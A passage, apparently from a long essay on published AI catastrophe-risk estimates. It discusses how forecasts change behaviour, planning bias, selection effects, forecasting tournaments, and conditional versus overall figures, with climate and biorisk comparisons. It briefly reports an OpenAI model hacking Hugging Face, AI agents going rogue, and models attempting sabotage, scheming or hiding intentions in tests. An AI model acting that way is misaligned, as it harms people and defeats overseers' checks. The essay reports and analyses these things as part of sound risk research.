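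Whether a forecast is self-defeating or self-fulfilling depends partly on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers in a bank run are trackers. Someone who takes up alignment research because too few people are doing it is a hermit. A company that will slow down only if its competitors do is a tracker, as is a company that speeds up because its competitors have. One published estimate can reach all of them, so it might improve safety research and worsen the race between companies at the same time.

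AI systems also learn from what people write about AI. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several fairly small language models from scratch and asked them to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of imagined situations. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. When the researchers added invented documents about misbehaving AI, making up about 1% of the training data, the figure rose to 51%. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

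The harm from gloomy text was less robust than the benefit from hopeful text. On questions the invented documents didn't cover, documents about bad AI made no difference, while documents about good AI still cut unsafe choices from 40% to 6%. After the usual further training for safety and helpfulness, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, though Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such text that did lasting damage. The documents described how AIs behave, not how likely a catastrophe is, so a statement like "my P(doom) is 20%" in training data probably has little effect on a model's behavior.

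### What warnings have changed so far

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is the best recent example of how people react to a published number. He posted it in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some readers took Hubinger's post as a safety warning, and others as a blunder or as fear marketing by a company weeks away from going public.

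Politicians reacted within days. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that a growing number of members of Congress were calling for regulation. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings.

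Despite the calls for laws, Congress had still not passed any, according to Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition that appeared soon afterwards. The petition presents Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown as a response to the warnings, and reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within days. If the warnings did prompt his call, they may have lowered the risk somewhat, but a petition is weak evidence for that.

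Other events could explain much of the reaction. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) noted that the warnings followed incidents of AI agents going rogue and the departure of several safety experts. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) suggests that such incidents strongly affect how people see AI's dangers. The consultancy first showed focus groups a script that referred to Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, and people dismissed the dangers as conjecture. It then replaced those references with an account of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them. Focus groups are small and the consultancy was looking for messages that work, but its finding is a reason not to attribute September's alarm to Hubinger's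 percentage alone.

A talk can change some people's estimates. At the Harvard event, the average estimate among 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the talk and co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which acknowledges that the audience may have felt pressure to agree with him. The survey didn't track whether anyone later changed jobs, gave money or wrote to a politician.

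Larger experiments suggest that warnings of extinction are a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the most effective. Telling people that danger is close may not help either. In a March 2024 survey described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Anil Menon and a colleague told different groups that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed. The survey was about unemployment, so people might react differently to a date for a catastrophe.

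Critics have also worried that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants' concern about present problems stayed high even after they read dramatic warnings, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities.

There is even less evidence about how published estimates affect funding and careers. The Future Fund's prizes suggest that it thought its grants should depend on its probabilities, but it collapsed before it could act on the answers. Coxon left Anthropic, Carlsmith joined it, and Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though all three consider the danger serious. They also know the field well enough to form their own views, so their choices are weak evidence of how a published figure affects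 everyone else.

None of this shows how much a percentage adds to a warning. To find out, researchers could randomly give people Hubinger's statement with or without "more than 10%", then track what they do over the following months. But this experiment would miss the reactions that probably matter most, those of a few hundred politicians, investors and company leaders. Nobody can yet say whether publishing a moderate estimate lowers the risk or raises it.

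### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Epidemiologists have more experience with forecasts that provoke a response. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 reported cases of Ebola by the following January, or 1.4 million cases including unreported ones. Governments and aid agencies greatly expanded their response. By the end of the epidemic, West Africa had reported fewer than 30,000 cases.

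In March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to prevent them. Britain locked down a week later, and its first wave killed roughly 50,000 people. The projection assumed no response at all, which Ferguson's team had said was unlikely, so the lower death toll didn't show whether it was right, though critics later called it a wild exaggeration. Even without a lockdown, the projection would not have been tested, because people had begun to stay at home before the government told them to.

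The preparedness paradox is the tendency to conclude from a mild outcome that the danger was never serious, when preparation made the outcome mild. The standard example is the year 2000 computer bug. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the experts had raised a false alarm. Sceptics can point out that some countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, but those countries used a lot of software that others had already repaired.

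A successful warning can make the next one less effective. Suppose the researcher in the first example publishes 50%, people make a full effort, and nothing terrible happens. If the public decides it was a false alarm and makes only half the effort when the researcher publishes 50% for an equally dangerous system, the risk will be 30% instead of 10%.

AI researchers could face the same reaction if the next few decades go well. A safe outcome would be only weak evidence against an earlier risk estimate of 20%, because that estimate implied an 80% chance of safety. Suppose an observer thinks a researcher who gave that estimate and a sceptic who put the risk at 2% are equally likely to be right. A safe outcome would have a 98% chance if the sceptic was right, so seeing one should lower the observer's confidence in the researcher only from 50% to 45%.

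It is even harder to tell whether safety work made the difference. The researcher's 20% might consist of three possibilities:

| What AI is like | Chance beforehand | Risk of catastrophe | Chance after a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never very dangerous | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Dangerous, but people's efforts work | 40% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Dangerous, and people's efforts fail | 20% | 90% | 2.5% |

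A safe outcome almost rules out the third possibility. It barely changes the relative odds of the other two, which are that the alarm was false and that safety researchers prevented a catastrophe.

Other evidence could distinguish between them. Epidemiologists can check how quickly a disease spreads and what share of infected people it kills, even if prevention stops the full epidemic. AI developers could likewise record whether their models attempted sabotage in tests, whether safety measures stopped them, and what happened at companies that took fewer precautions. Records of several serious attempts caught only by a new safety method would favour the second row of the table. Finding no attempts would favour the first, but only if the tests were good enough to catch an AI trying to hide its intentions.

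## Can safety researchers forecast the success of their own field?

An alignment researcher who allows for people's efforts when estimating P(doom), as Christiano did when he put the risk of takeover at 22%, has to predict what alignment researchers will achieve. The estimate is therefore partly about the researcher, even if they never share it. Some philosophers think nobody can rationally assign probabilities to their own decisions while still making them. Psychologists have found that people readily predict their own work and are often wrong.

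### Betting on your own decision

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote that almost anyone would find it "absurd" to have probabilities for things they control. Isaac Levi, another philosopher, later defended the same view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, while you are choosing between red and white wine for dinner, you can't rationally think you are 70% likely to choose red. Other diners can still bet on your choice, and you can still predict what you will order next Tuesday. The philosophers James Joyce and Alan Hájek disagree with this view, as Askell explains in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019).

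Spohn and Levi both used a common way of measuring belief. If you think an event is 70% likely, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Spohn argued that this method fails for your own choices. Say you would enjoy red wine a dollar more than white, and somebody offers you a $4 ticket that pays $10 if you order white. You should buy it and order white, because the $6 profit is more than the dollar of enjoyment you lose. If the ticket paid only $4.50, you should refuse it, because the profit would be only 50 cents. How likely you were to order white doesn't matter in either case.

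Levi showed that the fair price of a bet on your own choice is either zero or the full payout, so it can't reflect a 70% belief about what you will choose. If you prefer red wine to white, a ticket that pays a dollar when you order red is worth the full dollar, since you can simply order red, and a ticket on white is worth nothing.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek replies that betting prices are a poor measure of belief when the bet changes the event. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less sure, because he would lie awake worrying about the money. The price he would pay for that bet doesn't reveal how confident he was before anyone offered it. A bet on your choice of wine interferes with the choice in the same way.

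Levi also argued, without relying on bets, that people who are certain they will choose rationally can rule out everything except the best option, so they have nothing left to decide. Hájek answers that nobody should be completely certain of their own rationality, and that people deliberate because they don't yet know which option is best. An alignment researcher choosing between two projects usually doesn't know which is better.

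Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend part of Levi's and Spohn's view, but think much of the dispute is about words. They imagine a guest house owner asking a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a prediction. The guest would miss the point of the first question if he answered it by studying his past breakfasts. He can use them to answer the second, and he should if he has wrongly predicted toast every day for a week.

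Decisions about long projects involve both questions. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova says his opponents hold that people who are deliberating shouldn't consider predictions of what they will do. That seems too strict for a researcher who is offered an important project and has abandoned the last four. The researcher can decide to accept today, but finishing depends on hundreds of later decisions, and somebody else might be more likely to finish.

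### How much one researcher controls

Levi and Spohn's argument applies only to a researcher who is deciding right now what to do. Most of the safety work that a P(doom) estimate depends on will be done by other people or years from now, so even Levi and Spohn would accept that a researcher can predict it. Christiano's 2023 figures, for example, depended little on the research then under way.

Someone who can't have a probability for one event may also be unable to have one for another event that depends on it. Hájek gives the example of a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who thinks his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going, he can't have one for her worrying either. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher who was wondering whether to quit couldn't have a P(doom).

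The gap would be tiny, though. In the earlier example with 1,500 researchers, the risk was 15%, and adding or removing one researcher changed it by about 0.007 percentage points. A researcher who won't put a probability on quitting can still say that the risk is 15% if they stay and about 15.007% if they leave, so the overall risk must lie between the two.

The betting argument also becomes unconvincing. Someone holding a ticket that pays $1,000 if there is no catastrophe could add about seven cents to its expected value by becoming an alignment researcher. Nobody would change careers for that, so the ticket's price would be hardly more distorted than the price of a bet on the weather.

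The range would be wider for people with more control. If the head of a leading AI company is deciding whether to halt development, and thinks the risk is 10% with a halt and 18% without, Levi and Spohn would allow that person to give only the range from 10% to 18%. Everyone else could estimate the probability of a halt and use it to give a single figure.

A researcher's decision can also be evidence of what similar people will do. Hájek imagines a twin who faces the same choice as him and who he believes will choose the same way. If one researcher reads a persuasive argument that alignment is hopeless and quits, perhaps 300 others will read it and quit too. In the same example, losing 300 of the 1,500 researchers would raise the risk from 15% to about 17.6%. The first researcher should expect that higher risk after deciding to quit, but would have caused almost none of the increase.

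Hájek adds that groups deliberate and have beliefs too, and he finds it especially implausible that a group can't assign probabilities to its own choices. The alignment field is hardly a group in this sense, because nobody decides for all of it. Its members can forecast one another's choices much as outsiders would, though they know more about the work and have more reason to want it to succeed.

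### Optimism about one's own work

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know similar ones ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported asking 37 students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted only 49 days on average. In a later study, students named a date by which they were 99% sure of finishing an academic project, and 45% met it.

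If alignment researchers underestimate by the same ratio as the thesis writers, a method they expect in three years will take about five. Students in the 1994 experiments were no longer too optimistic when they connected their predictions with their past experience. Alignment researchers have little relevant experience to use this way, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Outsiders may not forecast better, because observers in the same experiments overestimated how long other people would take.

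In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The four-year deadline was a goal, not a forecast, and the team's end doesn't show that its technical plan was bad. But events that had little to do with research would have made anyone who counted on four years of the team's work too optimistic.

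Forecasts about climate technology provide some data on how accurately people predict progress in other efforts to prevent a disaster. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares some of the predictions with the outcomes.

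| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |

Both groups expected too much, and the specialists were further off. Two questions about climate aren't enough to show that alignment researchers overrate alignment, but they are a reason not to assume that people who know a protective technology well will be cautious in forecasting its success.

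### Who joins the field and what they feel able to say

Optimism about their own projects would make researchers' estimates of P(doom) too low, but the way people enter the field could make them too high. For example, 1,000 computer scientists might study the evidence, with 800 putting the risk at 10%, 100 at 2% and 100 at 30%. If only the most worried 100 join the field, everyone in it will say 30%, although the average among all 1,000 is 11%.

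Consistent with this explanation, 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This doesn't show that the specialists were wrong, since some people become worried because they have studied a danger closely.

Hope also affects who stays in alignment research. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible may campaign for a ban instead, as MIRI does, and someone who thinks it is easy will probably work on something else. Those who remain tend to think the problem is serious but solvable, which is roughly the view that a moderate estimate reflects.

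Safety organisations also have a financial reason to see the risk as serious but reducible. One that put the risk at 0.1% would struggle to raise money, and so would one that put it at 99% and thought nothing could lower it. People who work for AI companies have a different reason to keep their estimates low, because they may own shares and have to justify working there. But critics suspected Anthropic of marketing when Hubinger gave an alarming figure, so observers can find a financial motive for a high or a low estimate. It is hard to tell how strongly financial motives affect anyone's estimate, since a person could hold the same view for good reasons.

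Researchers may also avoid numbers that sound extreme. The tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had taken Ord's 10% as the highest estimate a sensible person could give. Such cues easily sway people without firm views. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

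A high risk estimate can seem low to a researcher whose colleagues are more alarmed. Buck Shlegeris regretted having calmly presented a plan with a 10–20% risk of takeover, and partly blamed the time he had spent arguing with people who gave much higher figures. His own estimate had also once been much higher, so 10–20% had come to feel small.

### Comparison with outside forecasters

Superforecasters have no careers in AI safety to protect, and they usually give much lower estimates than specialists do. The table shows median forecasts from the 2022 tournament, whose AI results Rose Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute. The table also covers a follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, described in the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

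| Study | Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Tournament | AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Follow-up | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% (the "concerned" group) | 0.12% (the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters) |

The organisers of the follow-up chose people because they disagreed, so the enormous gap between them is not typical. Still, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

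A low estimate can mean that the forecaster thinks AI is not very dangerous, or that they expect people to deal with the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel gives some evidence of the second. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median AI expert's estimate for 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before the death toll could get so high, so they were counting on the success of safety efforts in which they might have no part.

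The superforecasters on this panel generally took the risks of AI seriously. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%.

Outside estimates can't easily show whether safety researchers overrate their own field, because two mistakes may cancel out. A researcher might put the risk at 50% without safety work and expect that work to remove 70% of it, leaving 15%. If the risk without safety work is really 20%, and the work will remove only a quarter of it, the result is also 15%. An outsider who independently arrived at 15% would seem to confirm the researcher's judgement, even though the researcher had greatly overestimated both the danger and the value of the work.

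### What past forecasts have tested

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. For instance, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. A forecaster's good record so far is therefore little reason to prefer their estimate of the risk by 2100.

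Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take several years to validate the result formally. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

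The company leaders' record shows that insiders can forecast their own industry's work fairly well, though with a mild form of the planning fallacy. Todd says that what the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. But they had large budgets and could extend trends that many tests had measured. Safety researchers have no comparable trend for whether an AI will stay honest once people can no longer check its work.

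Todd scored predictions about AI's capabilities, use and revenue, but not about whether an alignment method will work or whether companies will adopt it. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics has good reason to expect AGI sooner, but no direct reason to change their estimate of the risk once AGI exists.

The two kinds of error can still combine. A researcher might expect an alignment method in three years and dangerous AI in six, leaving three years to spare. If the method takes five years and the AI arrives in four, the method comes a year too late.

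Some forecasts about the response to AI will be easier to score. Experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, but it was similar enough to suggest that a qualifying restriction may come sooner than the panel expected.

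AI systems could also provide forecasts from outside the field. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But forecasting what alignment research will achieve requires asking how likely catastrophe is if the research stops, and it is still uncertain how well these systems handle conditional questions like that.

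### Relying on other people's work

Researchers who are realistic about their own work can still underestimate the risk if they each expect too much of others. Shlegeris wrote that he sees his job as technical research to help developers make the best of their situation, and that making bad situations less likely is someone else's job. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but each side then has to forecast work it knows less well than its own.

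Suppose catastrophe is 50% likely if both alignment research and the campaign for a slowdown fail, and impossible if either succeeds. The alignment researchers know how badly their work is going and give it a 20% chance of success. The campaigners impress them, so they give a slowdown a 70% chance. By these estimates, both efforts fail 24% of the time (80% × 30%), so the researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 12%. The campaigners give their own work a 20% chance and alignment research 70%, so they also get 12%.

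If each group is right about its own work, both efforts fail in 64% of futures and the risk is 32%. The groups might find their agreement reassuring. Asking each group only about its own chances of success could reveal the mistake, although the planning fallacy might make those answers too high.

People can also make a correct estimate false by acting on it. In the example with 1,500 researchers, each can truthfully say that the risk is 15% and that their own departure would barely change it. If all of them leave for that reason, the risk rises to 50%. Economists call someone who enjoys a shared benefit but lets others do the work a free rider. As with a published forecast, the estimate is accurate only if it assumes the amount of work people will do once they believe it.

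An estimate can still include expected effort. An airline pilot can be almost certain that her plane will land safely because she expects to land it, but she would be foolish to conclude that she can leave the controls. Passengers deciding whether to board need to know how likely a safe landing is, while a pilot deciding whether to keep flying needs to know what would happen if she stopped.

Spohn argued that people's probabilities for their own acts play no part in deciding what to do. This point is useful here even if he was wrong that people can't have such probabilities. Joyce thinks they can, but agrees that the probabilities are no guide to whether an act is advisable. Liu and Price quote Joyce as saying that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". An alignment researcher who thinks "I will probably keep working, so the risk is low, so I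 can stop" makes a similar mistake, because the low figure depends on the work continuing.

The comparison with a pilot is weaker for a large field, where one departure would make little difference. Whether a career is worth a 0.007 percentage point reduction in risk depends on whose safety the researcher cares about. The researcher's own risk would fall by about half the yearly risk of dying on American roads, so a purely selfish person might well leave the work to others. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the same reduction would save an expected 560,000 lives.

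## Should researchers publish one figure, several conditional figures, or none?

People can't learn from a single P(doom) how much their own work would change the risk. Among people who worry about AI, some defend publishing one overall figure, some defend publishing several figures that each assume something different, and others defend publishing none.

### What one number is good for

To give an overall figure, a forecaster has to decide how likely each future is. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 60% if developers race and 5% under a strict treaty, but one thinks the treaty is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely. Their overall estimates are then 54.5% and 10.5%. If they published only the conditional figures, readers would not see this disagreement.

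Numbers also prevent some misunderstandings that words cause. If two people call a catastrophe "unlikely", one might mean 2% and the other 30%. A government that wants to rank AI against pandemics and nuclear war needs an overall figure for each.

These advantages disappear when people use the same number for different events or periods, as they often do with P(doom). Two people who exchange numbers can then end up worse informed, because they wrongly think they agree.

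### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky finds the term p(doom) unhelpful and wishes people would stop using it, although some of his readers assumed he had invented it. As early as 2008 he advised against using "non-numerical procedures to create what appear to be numerical probabilities". A gut feeling about AI expressed as 20% looks as if it came from data. Yudkowsky has also said that forcing intuitions into numerical probabilities may "do violence to your own mind".

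He would rather ask people for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. If somebody answers "an international ban on training larger models", listeners learn what that person thinks the danger is and what might stop it, neither of which they could learn from an answer of "20%".

Readers soon pointed out that his question has problems of its own. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and a treaty is very different from a rule that one company adopts. Several measures might work together although none is sufficient alone, or any one of several might be enough, so that none is necessary. Because no policy would reduce the risk to zero, anyone who answers still needs a probability to define "prevent", such as a remaining risk of 10%, 1% or 0.1%. It would be clearer to ask how likely extinction is if governments adopt a particular policy, but the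 answer would be a conditional estimate.

Other critics object that P(doom) harms conversations. People with high figures and people with low ones dismiss each other, so a number can become a sign of which group someone belongs to. Listeners who would accept a warning that companies are gambling with an unproven technology may reject it when it comes with a percentage. These are good reasons for campaigners to leave P(doom) out of their speeches, but they matter less to researchers who need estimates to plan their work.

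A more serious argument for publishing nothing is that the evidence so far may not favour anybody's figure. Each new measurement of an asteroid's path brings astronomers' estimates of an impact closer together. But a researcher who expects an AI takeover and another who expects institutions to cope may both have predicted that AI in 2026 would look much as it does. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely on both views shouldn't change either person's estimate. If they started at 80% and 2%, they should still be there, and their figures mostly describe their starting assumptions. This would fit the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk.

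The argument fails if the two researchers expect different things before any catastrophe. The pessimist should expect more models to attempt sabotage in tests, for example, or more safety methods to stop working as models improve. Researchers who publish a P(doom) could also publish predictions about these earlier events, which would give readers some way to check the assumptions behind the P(doom).

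### Risk given a lead, a developer or a kind of failure

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's objection, one person defended probabilities by describing how they use them in work on preventing AI takeover. They constantly think about the risk if AI systems scheme (pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals) and the risk if the systems don't. They also consider cases such as a responsible company having a three-year lead over its rivals. According to another reply, the most useful numbers give the chance of a bad outcome for a particular set of facts about misalignment and a particular strategy for dealing with it.

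Conditional risks, published with the probability of each condition, help researchers choose what to work on. Suppose a careless company is 70% likely to build the first dangerous AI, with a 40% risk of takeover, and a responsible company is 30% likely to build it, with a 20% risk. The overall risk is 34%. One project would lower the risk from a careless company to 30%, and another would lower the risk from a responsible company to 5%, but neither would help in the other case. The first project reduces the overall risk by 7 percentage points and the second by 4.5, even though the second makes a bigger difference in the case it was designed for. A researcher couldn't work this out from the 34% alone, or from the conditional risks without the probability of each kind of company.

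A researcher who publishes the risk in each case and the chance of each case has also published an overall figure, because readers can calculate it. But if AGI may come early or late, safety work may be extensive or slight, and governments may or may not slow development, there are already eight combinations. The forecaster needs a risk estimate for each, plus seven probabilities, since the eighth follows from the others. Most of the differences between these fifteen numbers would mean little if the forecaster's judgement is only as precise as Christiano says his is. It makes more sense to pick the one or two conditions that somebody's decision depends on.

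Conditional figures are also easy to misquote. One participant in the same discussion worried about asking someone to estimate the risk if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques. Developers will probably have different techniques by then, so the answer might be far higher than the risk the speaker expects, and others would repeat it as a forecast. Later accounts of Christiano's coin-flip estimate similarly changed its condition or dropped its deadline. Publishing an overall figure in the same sentence as the conditional one would make such mistakes less likely.

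### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate scientists have argued about the same choice for decades. Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, and people may emit less because scientists have warned them.

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of emissions in the 21st century and gave none of them a probability. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* recommends scenarios for systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or scientifically very uncertain. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from about 3 billion to 37 billion tonnes of carbon a year across the scenarios. Climate modellers could then estimate the warming under each. In 2007 the IPCC's estimates of warming by the end of the century, without new climate policies, ranged from 1.1°C to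 6.4°C.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) disagreed in the same journal. They argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Nakicenovic was the first author of the IPCC's scenario report.

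*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes the main argument on Schneider's side, which is that if experts don't provide probabilities, politicians will make up their own to suit their policies. Opponents of emissions cuts can point to the lowest scenario, and supporters of drastic cuts to the highest.

In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) identified "human reflexive uncertainty" as a reason such probabilities are hard to give. Dessai and van der Sluijs (2007) explain in *Uncertainty and Climate Change Adaptation* that any probability of future emissions is provisional, because publishing it may change what people emit. Dessai and Hulme nevertheless concluded that it was still unsettled whether policymakers need probabilities, since the answer depends on the decision. They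 saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities.

Researchers who did put probabilities on emissions got quite different answers. Dessai and van der Sluijs compare two studies from 2002 and 2003. One had a median of 20 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100. The other had a median of 14.1 billion and a 95% range of 10 to 20 billion, so the first study's median was at the top of the second study's range.

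A third researcher, Brian O'Neill, took the middle course by estimating probabilities within each of the IPCC's storylines. For one group of scenarios, the IPCC's figures for emissions in 2100 ranged only from 28 to 33 billion tonnes. O'Neill's 95% range for the same storyline was 14 to 32 billion. Even assuming a single broad course for society, he was much less certain about emissions than the IPCC's range suggested.

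Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop readers from supplying them. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change* warns that people who see a high, a middle and a low scenario tend to ignore the outer two and treat the middle one as a forecast. Many scenario developers therefore provide an even number, which leaves no middle one. Until the early 1980s, scientists studying the ozone layer made their models easier to compare by assuming that emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage ozone, would stay constant forever. They didn't claim this was realistic, but people often mistook those results for forecasts too.

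The ozone scientists also produced one of the best examples of conditional estimates helping people to agree. In 1984 they compared several models and found that, across a wide range of assumptions about other gases, constant CFC emissions would destroy very little ozone, while growth of more than about 1% a year would destroy a lot. People could therefore agree that growth was dangerous without agreeing on how likely it was. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, the 1984 result was crucial in persuading long-standing opponents of controls to accept limits on growth, and in 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC emissions.

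AI researchers can copy the format, but repeating the success would be harder. Atmospheric chemists had tested models of how a given amount of CFCs affects ozone. Nobody has a tested model of how a three-year slowdown would affect the risk of AI takeover, so a conditional estimate for AI may depend on judgement as much as an overall one does. A conditional estimate does separate a forecaster's views about politics from their views about the technology, so others can challenge each one separately.

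Lempert and colleagues suggest another way to avoid relying on exact probabilities. Analysts can start with a policy, look for futures in which it performs badly, and calculate how likely those futures would have to be before another policy was better. The earlier calculation about Plan A works this way. On the moderate forecaster's numbers, the agreement lowers the risk unless its chance of collapsing is above 33%, so a government that accepted those numbers wouldn't need to know whether that chance was 10% or 20%.

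### Conditional estimates of biological risk

A study of how AI could help people make biological weapons may be the most useful example for AI researchers to follow. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first overall and then under a series of assumptions. The table gives the experts' medians.

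| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would have to keep the most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove almost nine tenths of the added risk.

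The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions a risk of 1.5% and then one of 0.4% without explaining that they belong to different scenarios, so a reader could conclude that safeguards lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. The correct comparison is between 1.25% and 0.4%. The error is small, but it shows how easily a summary of even a careful study can omit a condition.

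Because the study gives both an overall and a conditional figure, readers can check whether the two are consistent. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given success on the virology test at 1.5% can give that success at most a one-in-five chance, because at one in five it would account for the entire 0.3%. Group medians don't have to obey this limit exactly, but the study's medians fit it, since most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030.

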